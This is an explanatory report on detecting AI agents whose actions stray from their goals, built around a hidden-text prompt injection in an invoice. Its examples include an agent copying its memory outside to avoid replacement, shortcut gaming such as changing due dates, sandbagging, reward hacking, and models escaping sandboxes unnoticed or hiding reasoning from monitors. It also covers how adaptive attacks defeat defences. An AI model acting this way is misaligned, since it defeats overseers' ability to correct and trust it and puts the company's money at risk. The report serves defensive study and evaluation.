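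### Which goal to compare with

Each kind of stated goal catches faults that the others miss, as these invented examples show.

| Goal | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | An employee asks the agent to pay one invoice, and it pays two | An employee asks for a colleague's salary, and the agent looks it up |
| The approved purpose | The salary search, because the agent's purpose is to pay invoices | The second payment, because paying invoices is the agent's job |
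| The declared plan | The agent announces that it will read and pay an invoice, but also edits the supplier's record | Any harmful step that the plan includes |

It makes sense to check an agent's actions against more than one standard. For example, AlignmentCheck, a detector in Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall software, looks for departures from both policy and the user's goal, according to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*.

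*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that relies mainly on the user's requests. It adds any new requests from each user message to its list of goals. A company would also need a way to remove goals, or the detector would still treat a payment that the employee had cancelled as wanted.

A declared plan is most useful if the agent writes it before reading anything from outside the company. If the coordinating agent wrote its plan after opening the invoice, the plan could already include the false account, and the payment would then match the plan.

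### Why actions diverge from a goal

An agent's actions can diverge from its goal for several reasons, which need different fixes. The white line in the invoice is hostile input, text from an outsider that changed what the agent did. An agent can also misunderstand its task. If an employee asks it to pay "the March invoice", it may pay the one dated March when the employee meant the one due in March.

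A third cause is a shortcut that satisfies the wording of the goal but not its purpose. An agent told to make sure that no invoice is overdue by Friday might change the due dates. Finally, the model may have an aim of its own that it picked up in training. For example, an agent might copy its memory to an outside server because it expects the company to replace it.

An investigator can often tell whether the cause was hostile input, a misunderstanding or an aim of the model's own. Rerunning the step without the outside text shows whether hostile input is a likely cause. A misunderstanding usually appears in the agent's plan, for example as a reference to the wrong invoice. An aim of the model's own is the hardest to establish because the model may leave it out of its written reasoning, so the evidence has to come mostly from what the agent did.

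An agent taking shortcuts to complete its task can look like one pursuing its own aims. *What sandbox-breaking AI swarms reveal about tomorrow's cyber threats*, an episode of the Talos Takes podcast from Cisco's security researchers, discusses incidents in which groups of agents appeared to coordinate and work around constraints to complete their tasks. Shortcuts explain this behavior better, since the agents were still working on their tasks, but agents with their own aims could behave the same way for a long time.

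Jia and colleagues propose checking whether an action serves the intended tasks, rather than whether it is harmful. This helps with hostile instructions that look innocent, but less with shortcuts, because changing the due dates does serve the manager's request as written.

An agent can also cause harm while pursuing its goal, even without an attacker or a shortcut. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent copies a popular but insecure database query from a web page. The query does what the user asked for, so it doesn't depart from the goal. A separate LlamaFirewall scanner, which looks for security flaws in code, rejects it. Checking whether actions fit a goal therefore can't replace ordinary checks for harm.

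### Rules over sequences of actions

The simplest rules flag a single event. An example in the security company Superagent's documentation on *creating rules* flags any attempt to read a file called `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. Such a rule is easy to understand, but it also flags an agent that needs the password for its job.

A sequence rule detects several events that happen in order. In Datadog's *Sequence*, a guide to rules for its security monitoring product, the events must occur within a set time and involve a related entity, such as the same user or computer. The events can come from different logs, so a rule can connect steps that look harmless when each log is viewed separately.

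Cisco released Project Quarry, a rule language for AI agents, in October 2026. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, says it targets attacks that emerge only across sequences of benign actions. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* compares it with Snort, YARA and Sigma, which gave security teams common rule formats for network traffic, malicious files and event logs.

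Quarry turns each rule into a finite-state automaton, a simple program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. Goodtech gives the example of an agent that reads a file of secrets and then contacts an outside server within four steps. A rule for this could work as follows:

1. The automaton starts in a waiting state and receives the session's messages, tool calls and results in order.
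2. When the agent reads a file of secrets, the automaton moves to a second state and starts counting steps.
3. If the agent contacts an outside server within four steps, the automaton raises an alert.
4. If it doesn't, the automaton returns to the waiting state.

Rules can also use machine learning where exact matching works poorly. A classifier might judge whether a document contains suspicious instructions, while the automaton checks what the agent did next. An alert includes the operations and text that triggered it, so an analyst can check the result (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*).

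Quarry works on saved logs and on running agents, but it leaves blocking to other software. Cisco advises people to review any AI-written rules before turning on blocking. According to Superagent's *Rule language*, each rule in its product can be set to monitor, enforce or disabled, so people can similarly try out a rule before enforcing it.

The main weakness of sequence rules is that they catch only the patterns their writers anticipated. An attacker who knows about the four-step window can make the agent take five harmless steps between reading the secrets and sending them. A longer window would catch this but would also flag more legitimate work, because agents often read an access key and then use it to contact an outside service.

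It is also unclear how well Quarry would have handled a real case. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators reconstructed looked ordinary. Antipov reports that Cisco has not run Quarry on the logs from that attack, but has used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have detected it.

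For the invoice case, a company could start with a rule that flags any payment after the agent receives an outside document. That rule would flag every invoice. A third condition makes it useful:

```
Alert if, within one trace:
  1. the agent receives a document from outside the company
  2. the agent instructs a payment
  3. the account in the instruction is not in the supplier file
```

Another rule could detect the hidden text itself. Quarry lets developers add text recognition for images, which software could use to read the invoice as it appears on a screen and compare the result with the text that the model received. The second account number would appear only in the model's version. This rule would also flag some harmless documents, such as scans with invisible text that makes them searchable, but a difference in an account number rarely has a harmless explanation.

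### Statistical baselines

A baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour, such as how many tool calls it makes, which systems it contacts and how much it pays. Software then scores each new task by how unusual it is. One simple score is

*A* = −log₂ *p*₁ − log₂ *p*₂ − … − log₂ *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the share of past tasks that were at least as unusual in one respect. Something that happens in half of all tasks adds 1 point, and something that happens in one task out of 1,024 adds 10.

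With invented shares, the false payment might score as follows:

| Feature | This payment | Share of past payments at least as unusual | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 10:03 | Nearly all | 0 |
| Amount | 18,400 euros | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| Account | New to the company | 1 in 32 | 5 |
| Total | | | 7 |

An alert threshold of 10 would miss this payment, but a threshold of 7 would catch it. If the features are independent, though, at least one payment in 128 would reach 7, so a company that makes 200 payments a day would get one or two alerts a day. Most would be for harmless first payments to new suppliers.

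Choosing a better feature helps more than changing the threshold. New accounts are fairly common because companies keep finding new suppliers, but established suppliers rarely change their accounts. If only one payment in 1,024 goes to a different account from the supplier's previous one, that feature adds 10 points instead of 5. The total rises to 12, and the payment triggers an alert.

The score also counts some oddities twice. If new suppliers tend to send large first invoices, a new account and a large amount will often appear together, so adding their points makes an ordinary first payment look stranger than it is. More advanced methods model how the features vary together, but they need more past data and their scores are harder to explain to a reviewer.

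A baseline compares an agent's actions with its past behaviour rather than its goal, so it will flag a legitimate but unusual request and miss a fault that has been there from the start. A new agent has no past behaviour to compare with, and a model update can abruptly change how an agent behaves. Baselines also require each agent to have its own identity, because ten agents sharing one account behave so variously that very little looks unusual.

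### A second model that judges each step

A second AI model can read the trace and judge whether each action serves the task. This method handles requests in ordinary language and doesn't need a list of known attacks. Task Shield works roughly like this:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from each new message, including implied ones and ones inside other instructions. Instructions from the user become goals.
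2. For each instruction that comes from the agent or a tool, the model scores how much it contributes to each of the user's goals, from 0 for no contribution to 1 for a direct one.
3. Task Shield adds up the scores. If the total is 0, it treats the instruction as misaligned.
4. It stops a misaligned tool call before the call runs, and gives the agent a warning and a reminder of the user's goals. If the instruction came from a tool's output, the agent receives the output together with the warning.

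For an instruction *e* and the user's goals *t*, the total is

*S*(*e*) = Σ *s*(*e*, *t*)

In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day. The agent's request to the calendar scores 0.9. The calendar's reply contains a hidden instruction to email text to a hacker. Task Shield flags this instruction because it scores 0.

Only a total of exactly 0 counts as misaligned, so an instruction that scores 0.1 passes, as does one that scores 0.9. Jia and colleagues use a scale because they found yes-or-no judgements too coarse for ambiguous cases, such as steps that help only indirectly. But the rule protects a user with many goals less well, because a hostile instruction needs only a slight connection to one of them.

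Task Shield would probably miss the white line in the invoice. The employee asked the agent to pay, a payment needs an account number, and the line supplies one, so the line should score well above 0. Jia and colleagues deliberately allow tools to fill in details that the user left out, such as a dentist's contact details when the user wants an appointment. Task Shield may treat a false account number as the same kind of detail.

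AlignmentCheck checks the agent's output for signs that its goal has changed. In Meta's example, a user asks an agent to plan a beach holiday, and a travel site contains a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an attacker. Another LlamaFirewall scanner, PromptGuard, first checks the page for phrases typical of such attacks. If PromptGuard misses the instruction, AlignmentCheck can halt the agent when it starts to summarise the chat history, before it sends anything.

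Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall, which they developed, in production. But the holiday attack is easier to spot than the false invoice payment, because planning a holiday never requires sending a chat history to a stranger. AlignmentCheck might still flag an invoice that contains two accounts as odd, but the agent's goal would not have changed.

A judge would do better with access to the supplier file, but the company could then compare the two account numbers with a line of ordinary code, which costs less to run and whose result can't be changed by persuasive text. A second model is more useful where no such comparison exists, such as in deciding whether an email to a supplier discloses more than the task requires.

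An attack that works on the agent can also work on the judge, because the judge may read the same hostile text. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues used the same model for the agent and for Task Shield, so both could have the same weaknesses. Using a different model for the judge would reduce this risk. The judge also adds delay and more model calls. For example, comparing five instructions with three goals takes 15 scores.

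### Tracking the inputs behind an action

Input tracking follows information from its source to the action it influences. Wang and colleagues describe such methods as information-flow defences, which track how untrusted data spreads, and name CaMeL and Fides among the systems in this area. The basic method has three steps:

1. **Label the sources.** The employee's request and the supplier file get the label 0, for trusted. The invoice gets the label 1, for untrusted.
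2. **Pass the labels on.** A value takes the highest label of anything that went into it. A number that the model picked after reading the request and the invoice therefore gets max(0, 1) = 1.
3. **Check before acting.** A policy sets which labels are acceptable for each part of an action. For a payment, the destination must have the label 0.

The false account number has the label 1, so the software stops the payment. It doesn't need to detect the white line or recognise it as an attack. It would also stop the payment if the agent had taken the supplier's real account number from the invoice, because the policy depends on where the number came from, not whether it is correct.

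A simple version of this method would stop nearly every action by an agent that regularly reads outside documents. Once the model has read an untrusted document, everything it writes gets the label 1, including the amount and the name of the supplier, so the agent would soon have no trusted data left to act on.

Developers can avoid this by dividing the work. One model reads only the employee's request and writes the plan, which is to pay the account listed in the supplier file. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns only the invoice number and the amount. Ordinary code then looks up the account and checks that the amount matches the approved one. The white line can still mislead the second model, but it cannot change which account is paid.

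*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases a related defence on a graph of how an agent's tool calls depend on each other. Such designs work best for tasks with a predictable structure. If an agent's next step depends on what a document says, such as a customer's complaint, the plan can't be complete until the agent has read it.

Data can also lose its label when one agent stores it and another reads it later. Suppose one agent copies the false account number into the supplier file, and another agent reads it there a week later. If the file counts as trusted, the number now counts as trusted too. The company therefore needs to store the label with the number, or let only authorised people change account details.

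*MELON* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also measures influence, by running each step twice, once normally and once with the user's task masked. It identifies an attack if the two runs produce similar actions. This builds on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends less on the user's task and more on the attacker's. If an agent still emails a hacker when the user's request is masked, the instruction must have come from somewhere else.

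The invoice would probably get past this check. The white line only replaces one account with another and contains no request to pay, so with the employee's request masked, the model would be unlikely to send money and the two runs would differ. An attack that changes a detail of the user's task is harder to find this way than one that adds a new task.

### Gradual drift

On a long task, an agent can move away from its goal even if no single step looks wrong. Suppose a manager asks the coordinating agent to reduce late-payment fees. In the first week it pays the oldest invoices first, in the second it pays invoices on the day they arrive, and by the fourth it pays them before anyone has approved them. Each change is small and serves the original request.

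Lost instructions can have the same effect. Some agents summarise old messages to make room for new ones. If the summary leaves out "only approved invoices", the agent will go on working towards the goal without that limit. The detector should therefore keep a copy of the original request outside the agent's memory.

The software also needs to compare actions with the original goal, not with the previous step. Suppose each new sub-goal keeps 95% of the meaning of the one before. Every comparison between neighbouring steps gives 95%, which looks fine, but after 20 steps only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original meaning is left.

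Baselines that keep updating have the same problem. A baseline that covers the last 30 days will gradually include the early payments, until paying unapproved invoices counts as normal. A second, fixed baseline from the agent's last successful test would reveal the change. The monitor that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose uses a fixed baseline of this kind. When the agent's assigned job changes, somebody has to approve a new one.

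### Faults visible only across several agents

Sometimes every agent behaves normally and only the combination is suspicious. Suppose one agent maintains the supplier file and another pays invoices. An attacker persuades the first agent to change a supplier's account, and two minutes later the second agent sends a payment to the new account. The payment matches the supplier file, so it would pass most of the checks described so far. A rule limited to a single trace would also miss the connection, because the two events belong to different tasks.

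A rule can catch this if it groups events by supplier instead of by task. It could flag any payment to a supplier whose account details changed within the past week, whichever agents were involved, until a person has confirmed the change with that supplier. Ten agents might also each send 20,000 euros to the same account without exceeding their individual limits of 25,000. To detect this, the company needs a baseline for each receiving account as well as for each agent.

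Checking an agent's actions against its goal depends on what the logs contain. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes logs of individual model and tool calls from logs of the messages and handoffs between agents. A company with only the first kind can count each agent's payments but may not be able to tell which agent asked for them.

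The survey also warns that records with the same structure may differ in meaning. If one agent's "amount" field includes tax and another's doesn't, a rule that compares them will raise false alarms on legitimate payments. Somebody has to check what each field means before writing rules that combine the logs.

### When the alert would come in the invoice case

All of these detectors could run in the employee's company, which has the request, the document and the supplier file. The table assumes that the payment instruction is held until the check is complete.

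| Detector | Alert | Earliest step | Before the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: outside document, then payment | Yes, but for every invoice | Payment instruction | Yes |
| Same rule with the supplier file | Yes | Payment instruction | Yes |
| Baseline of times, amounts and new accounts | No, with a threshold of 10 | None | No |
| Baseline that includes each supplier's usual account | Yes | Payment instruction | Yes, if the score is immediate |
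| Task Shield | Probably not | None | No |
| AlignmentCheck | Uncertain | Second model call, when the agent picks the account | Yes, if it raises an alert |
| Input tracking with a rule for destinations | Yes | Payment instruction | Yes |
| *MELON* | Probably not | None | No |

The same detectors can be too late if they read stored traces, because spans usually arrive only after the operation has finished. A detector that analyses the day's traces overnight would find the false payment hours after the thief received the money. Payment checks should therefore run in the gateway or in the agent's own framework, where they can hold the instruction.

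The payment company could run a detector too. It has neither the employee's request nor the invoice, so it can't judge whether the payment fits the goal. But it knows which accounts this customer has paid before, and could ask for confirmation before it sends 18,400 euros to a new one. That would be a useful second check if the employee's company had no detector of its own.

### Are goals too vague to compare against?

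People rarely state their goals precisely, which makes it hard to judge whether an agent's actions fit them. "Sort out the supplier problem" could justify a refund, an angry email or a new contract. Benchmarks for agents are often vague too. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* reports that 85% of the benchmarks it examined lack concrete policies and rely instead on loosely specified goals or common sense.

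A tool's output can define an agent's goal. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete their to-do list, which contains "pay electricity bill" and "buy groceries". The agent has to take its tasks from the list, so it would also take any that an attacker had added. A detector that compares actions with the user's request would have difficulty telling the user's tasks from the attacker's, because the request covers everything on the list.

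The usual reply is that a company can turn a goal into permitted actions and limits before work begins. For the invoice, these could be:

| Part of the task | Limit |
|---|---|
| Documents | Fetch invoice INV-2041 from the supplier's agent |
| Payments | One |
| Amount | Exactly 18,400 euros |
| Destination | The account in the supplier file |
| Changes to records | Mark this invoice as paid, nothing else |
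| Deadline | Stop after one hour |

Software can check every line without interpreting the employee's intentions, and the fourth line would stop the false payment. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* found that exact rules can enforce 74% of the policy requirements in benchmarks that specify policies, often with simple mechanisms that need few resources. In its tests, these rules improved safety and security without making the agents less useful.

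That 74% covers only requirements somebody had already written down, and the benchmarks with clear policies may have simpler tasks than most. So the result supports the reply for jobs such as paying invoices, where a finance department probably already has written rules. It supports it much less for a research agent asked to find out why costs have risen.

For open-ended tasks, limits on harm are usually easier to write than a list of permitted steps. The research agent could be allowed to read any web page or internal report, but not to send data outside the company or change any records. The to-do list agent could be limited to paying companies that the user has paid before. These limits don't establish whether the agent is doing what the user wants, but they reduce the damage if it isn't.

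Employees won't write a table like this for every request. A company can prepare a template for each common type of task, and a model can fill in the details from the request before it reads any outside text. For a high-tier agent, a person should confirm the limits. The limits will sometimes stop legitimate work, for example when a supplier really has changed its bank. The agent should then ask a person to confirm the new account by calling the supplier on a number the company already had, not the one on the invoice.

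## How well does detection work?

In tests, detectors that read agent traces catch most crude attacks and most obvious cheating. They do much worse against attackers who know how the detector works, and they often flag several per cent of legitimate work. That false-alarm rate is tolerable in a benchmark where many traces are bad, but not in a company where nearly every action is legitimate.

### Ten bad actions in a million

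Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which diverge from their stated goals. A detector catches 90% of the divergent actions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Each day it raises nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so reviewers have to open about 1,100 alerts for every real case they find. If the false alarm rate were 0.01%, nine of about 109 alerts would be true, or one in twelve.

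The share of alerts that are real is

*P* = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *r* is the share of divergent actions that the detector catches, *f* is the share of legitimate actions that it flags, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all actions that diverge. In the example, *b* is 0.00001. When divergence is this rare, false alarms matter far more than the catch rate. Catching all ten divergent actions would add one true alert a day and leave the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about nine legitimate actions in a million.

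Using two detectors can improve or worsen detection, depending on how the organisation combines them. The table assumes that each alert takes five minutes to review and that the paired detectors make unrelated mistakes.

| Detectors | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 1% false alarms | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
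| One, with 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| Two with 1% each, alert if either flags | 9.9 | 19,900 | 0.05% | 1,659 hours |
| Two with 1% each, alert only if both flag | 8.1 | 100 | 7% | 9 hours |

Reviewing the flagged actions in the first row would take more than a hundred full-time reviewers. Blocking every flagged action automatically would save the reviewers' time but stop 10,000 legitimate actions a day.

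Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would miss about one more case a day, and an attacker would have to fool only one of the two. The reduction is also smaller when detectors make the same mistakes, as they often do. If the second one repeated a fifth of the first one's false alarms, about 2,000 would remain instead of 100. It therefore makes sense to pair detectors that use different evidence, such as an AI model that reads the trace and a baseline of past payments.

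Watching fewer actions can work better than adding detectors. Suppose 2,000 of the million actions are payments, and these include five of the ten divergent ones. The detector with 1% false alarms, applied only to payments, would raise four or five true alerts and about 20 false ones, which one person could review in two hours. The other five divergent actions would need another control, but should do less damage if the risk tiers are right.

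A published false alarm rate means little unless readers know whether it is per action or per task. If its mistakes are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of actions will wrongly flag about a third of 40-action tasks (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). A detector that wrongly flags 1% of tasks raises far fewer false alarms, but both could be described as having a 1% false alarm rate.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to prove. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* legitimate traces, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 legitimate traces without a false alarm. The check by Dai and colleagues, which compared agents' records with an outside log, raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, so its true rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

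### Hostile input

Researchers often test defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks, such as managing email or a bank account, and 629 attack cases. The following results date from 2025 and involve models that are now old. Jia and colleagues reported that attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 2.07% of cases when it was protected by Task Shield, which scores instructions against the user's goals. The agent still completed about 70% of the users' tasks. Chennabasappa and colleagues reported that LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

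An attack can also fail because the agent ignores it, so these figures are not detection rates. In a separate test, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that looks for a change of goal, caught more than 80% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate below 4%. At a rate of 4%, a million legitimate actions would produce 40,000 false alarms.

The more serious weakness is that most such tests use a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can try a defence, see what it blocks and change the wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) systematically adapted their attacks in this way against twelve published defences. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. One of the twelve was MELON, which runs each step a second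 time with the user's task masked.

Defences that don't need to recognise an attack have an advantage here. CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees on, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seven-point drop matters, but the added security is probably worth it for payments.

A good AgentDojo score would not show that a detector can handle the invoice case. The benchmark's attacks give the agent an extra task, such as sending money to a stranger, while the white line in the invoice only changes a detail of the requested task.

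### Unwanted behaviour by the model

Reported detection rates are highest for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In a study summarised in OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agent logs but missed some subtle cases. Detection rates for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, ranged from 71% to 81%. All the sandbagging examples were synthetic, so the rate for natural ones could be quite different.

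The same news summary reports about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about two alerts in five were real. These figures are secondhand and best treated as approximate. The ratio also depends heavily on how common the misbehaviour is. If it were ten times rarer and the detector no better, there would be about 15 false alarms for each real catch instead of 1.5.

Many false alarms come from agents that try honestly and fail, because failed work can look suspicious. For example, an agent may report success on a program that doesn't run. A monitor that flags every failure will catch plenty of cheating without being able to distinguish it from honest failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests whether monitors can make this distinction, using exploit attempts and a matched set of honest failures. Some monitors are given only the task and the agent's final report, while others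 also get a full log of actions and results recorded outside the agent.

The study finds that a more capable monitor separates the two better. It measures capability by how often a model can do the task itself. Gemini succeeded in nine attempts out of ten, a model with 8 billion parameters in two, and one with 3 billion in none. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's success rate runs from 60% to 98%. But the finding is plausible, since a monitor that can't do a task will have trouble telling a clever solution from a trick.

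The study's pass marks are modest given the arithmetic above. A monitor passes the main test if it raises false alarms on no more than 20% of honest failures and has an AUC of at least 0.70. The AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen exploit attempt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a company's agents run 25,000 tasks a day and honestly fail at 5% of them, a monitor that only just passed could raise 250 false alarms a day from those failures alone.

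Even the labels in such tests are uncertain. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, uses two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, to decide whether an agent cheated. They agreed on 93.6% of all runs and on 86.4% of runs on tasks whose data contained nothing to learn. Most runs on those tasks got the same label, so the judges would have agreed on roughly 72% of them by chance. They disagreed mainly about how good a score had to be before they stopped attributing it to luck.

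The team then compared the judges with human labels on deliberately difficult cases. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases (76%). When the two judges agreed with each other, they matched it in 18 of 23 (78%). A second judge of the same kind therefore added very little on hard cases, because the two shared errors, and this same problem undermines the last row of the table. The sample is too small and selective to estimate general accuracy, and the human labels may sometimes be wrong.

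The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, without triggering an alert. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

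Some of the other 55% of attempts may have failed on their own, so the monitor did not necessarily catch them all. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the result shows what the model can do rather than what customers should expect. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This supports using strong sandboxes even where a monitor exists, because they force an agent to take steps that are easier to see.

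### Finding the step or agent at fault

An alert that a task went wrong is more useful if it also shows where. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, tests whether models can locate errors in 148 agent traces, in which people marked 841 errors. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for identifying both the type of error and its location.

Who&When, another benchmark from 2025, by Zhang and colleagues, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2%. AgenTracer, a later project, trained a small model for this task that beat much larger general models from 2025 by up to 18% on Who&When.

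Models have improved a great deal since these scores were measured, so today's would very probably do better, but the scores show that finding the step was much harder than finding the agent. A tool that is better at finding the agent than the step can still save time, because if it correctly picks one agent out of four, the investigator has perhaps a quarter of the trace left to read.

It is also hard to decide which answer is correct. Who&When defines the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have let the task succeed. In the invoice case, the natural choice is the second model call, where the coordinating agent picked the false account. But the task would also have succeeded if the supplier's agent had sent a clean file, even though that agent did what it was asked to do. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark one of these as wrong, while an investigator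 needs to know about both.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors the agents its own staff use, and has described the system more fully than most companies. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, the system has four automated layers before people respond:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations.
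2. A model that acts as a reviewer.
3. An agent that investigates.
4. A further automated investigation.

The company also monitors every reinforcement learning run (in which a model learns from scored attempts) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The order makes sense given the base rates. A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made, so it can cover a very large volume of work. An investigating agent needs far more computation and is practical only for the small share of cases that look suspicious. A probe also uses different evidence from a model that reads text, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. The first layer is the weak point of any such chain if later layers examine only what it flags, because they cannot recover a case it missed.

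OpenAI described an earlier version in March 2026. According to LLMBase, a technology news site, it read whole conversations, including written reasoning, tool calls and outputs, across all standard internal deployments, and people from the Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams investigated possible problems. IT Brief UK reports that tens of millions of monitored runs produced roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity in real conversations. The usual problem was an agent that tried too hard to finish its task and bent the rules.

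If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one run in 20,000 (0.005%) led to a moderate alert. People can review that many alerts. But the figures don't show how many alerts were false, or whether the rate is low because the detector is accurate or because its threshold is high. Many alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the number of spontaneous problems was even smaller.

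How much the monitor missed is harder to establish. It flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, but this is a weak test because employees report only what they notice. OpenAI now also uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. All are needed because an audit of ordinary traffic is very unlikely to find a rare miss. If a detector misses one action among a million, an auditor who checks 1,000 unflagged actions at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Simulated attacks show whether the detector catches actions already known to be attacks, but they cover only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to simulate.

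Outside testers have found gaps in a leading laboratory's monitoring, as Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report.

### How far does written reasoning help?

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch contradictions between the reasoning and the outputs that a monitor reading only the outputs would miss. When AISI tested Anthropic's models for sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to behave this way, so the value of reading the reasoning can vary between models.

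Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and the models often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Asking them afterwards didn't reliably reveal it either. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

One argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is that if the model has to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, it also has to do so to plan something complicated and harmful, and a monitor can read those steps. This argument weakens as models do more without writing anything down. AISI measured this change with mathematics problems that models had to solve without showing their working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier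 was about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several properties that make models easier to monitor but are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties have weakened faster than they anticipated.

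These changes matter less in the invoice case than they might seem to, because copying an account number from a document takes so little reasoning that even an old model could do it without writing a word about it. A check on where the account number came from would work equally well whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning is more valuable on long, open-ended tasks, where there may be no such check. On those tasks, a monitor should read both the reasoning and the actions, and it should never drop an alert about an action because the reasoning looks innocent.

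### Models that notice tests

Detection scores come from tests, and models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test. The model didn't necessarily believe this or behave differently each time. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate for real work. If the model had the same thought in 90% of its ordinary tasks, the thought would do little to help it distinguish tests from real work.

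凤凰网科技 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. A model that behaves better under monitoring will look safer in tests than it is. This could also affect detectors, because researchers have to collect traces of bad behaviour from models that misbehave in tests, and these may be the careless cases. A detector could score 98% on those traces and still miss a model that misbehaves only when it appears to be unmonitored.

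OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers actively look for bad behaviour. When monitoring covers real use, the tasks are real, so there is no test for the model to notice, but nobody knows in advance which actions are bad.

A company can make tests out of its own past work. It could take a real invoice from last year, change only the account number, and run the whole task again with payments disconnected from the bank. The model would have little evidence that it was being tested, because everything except one number is genuine, and the company would know the right answer.

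### What no benchmark tests

Existing benchmarks each cover part of the problem. In their survey of provenance in agent systems, Wang and colleagues rated 25 benchmark entries and found none that evaluates the complete chain, from the sources an agent used, through its tool calls and memory, to the diagnosis of a failure. They derived this result from their ratings with a fixed rule, so others can check it entry by entry, but no independent second coder checked the ratings. A suitable benchmark may exist outside the survey's curated sample, but it can't be in wide use.

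A company therefore cannot tell from any single score how well its monitoring would handle the invoice payment. A detector might recognise prompt injection well but still depend on a document that the supplier's system never recorded. In their separate survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues warn that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

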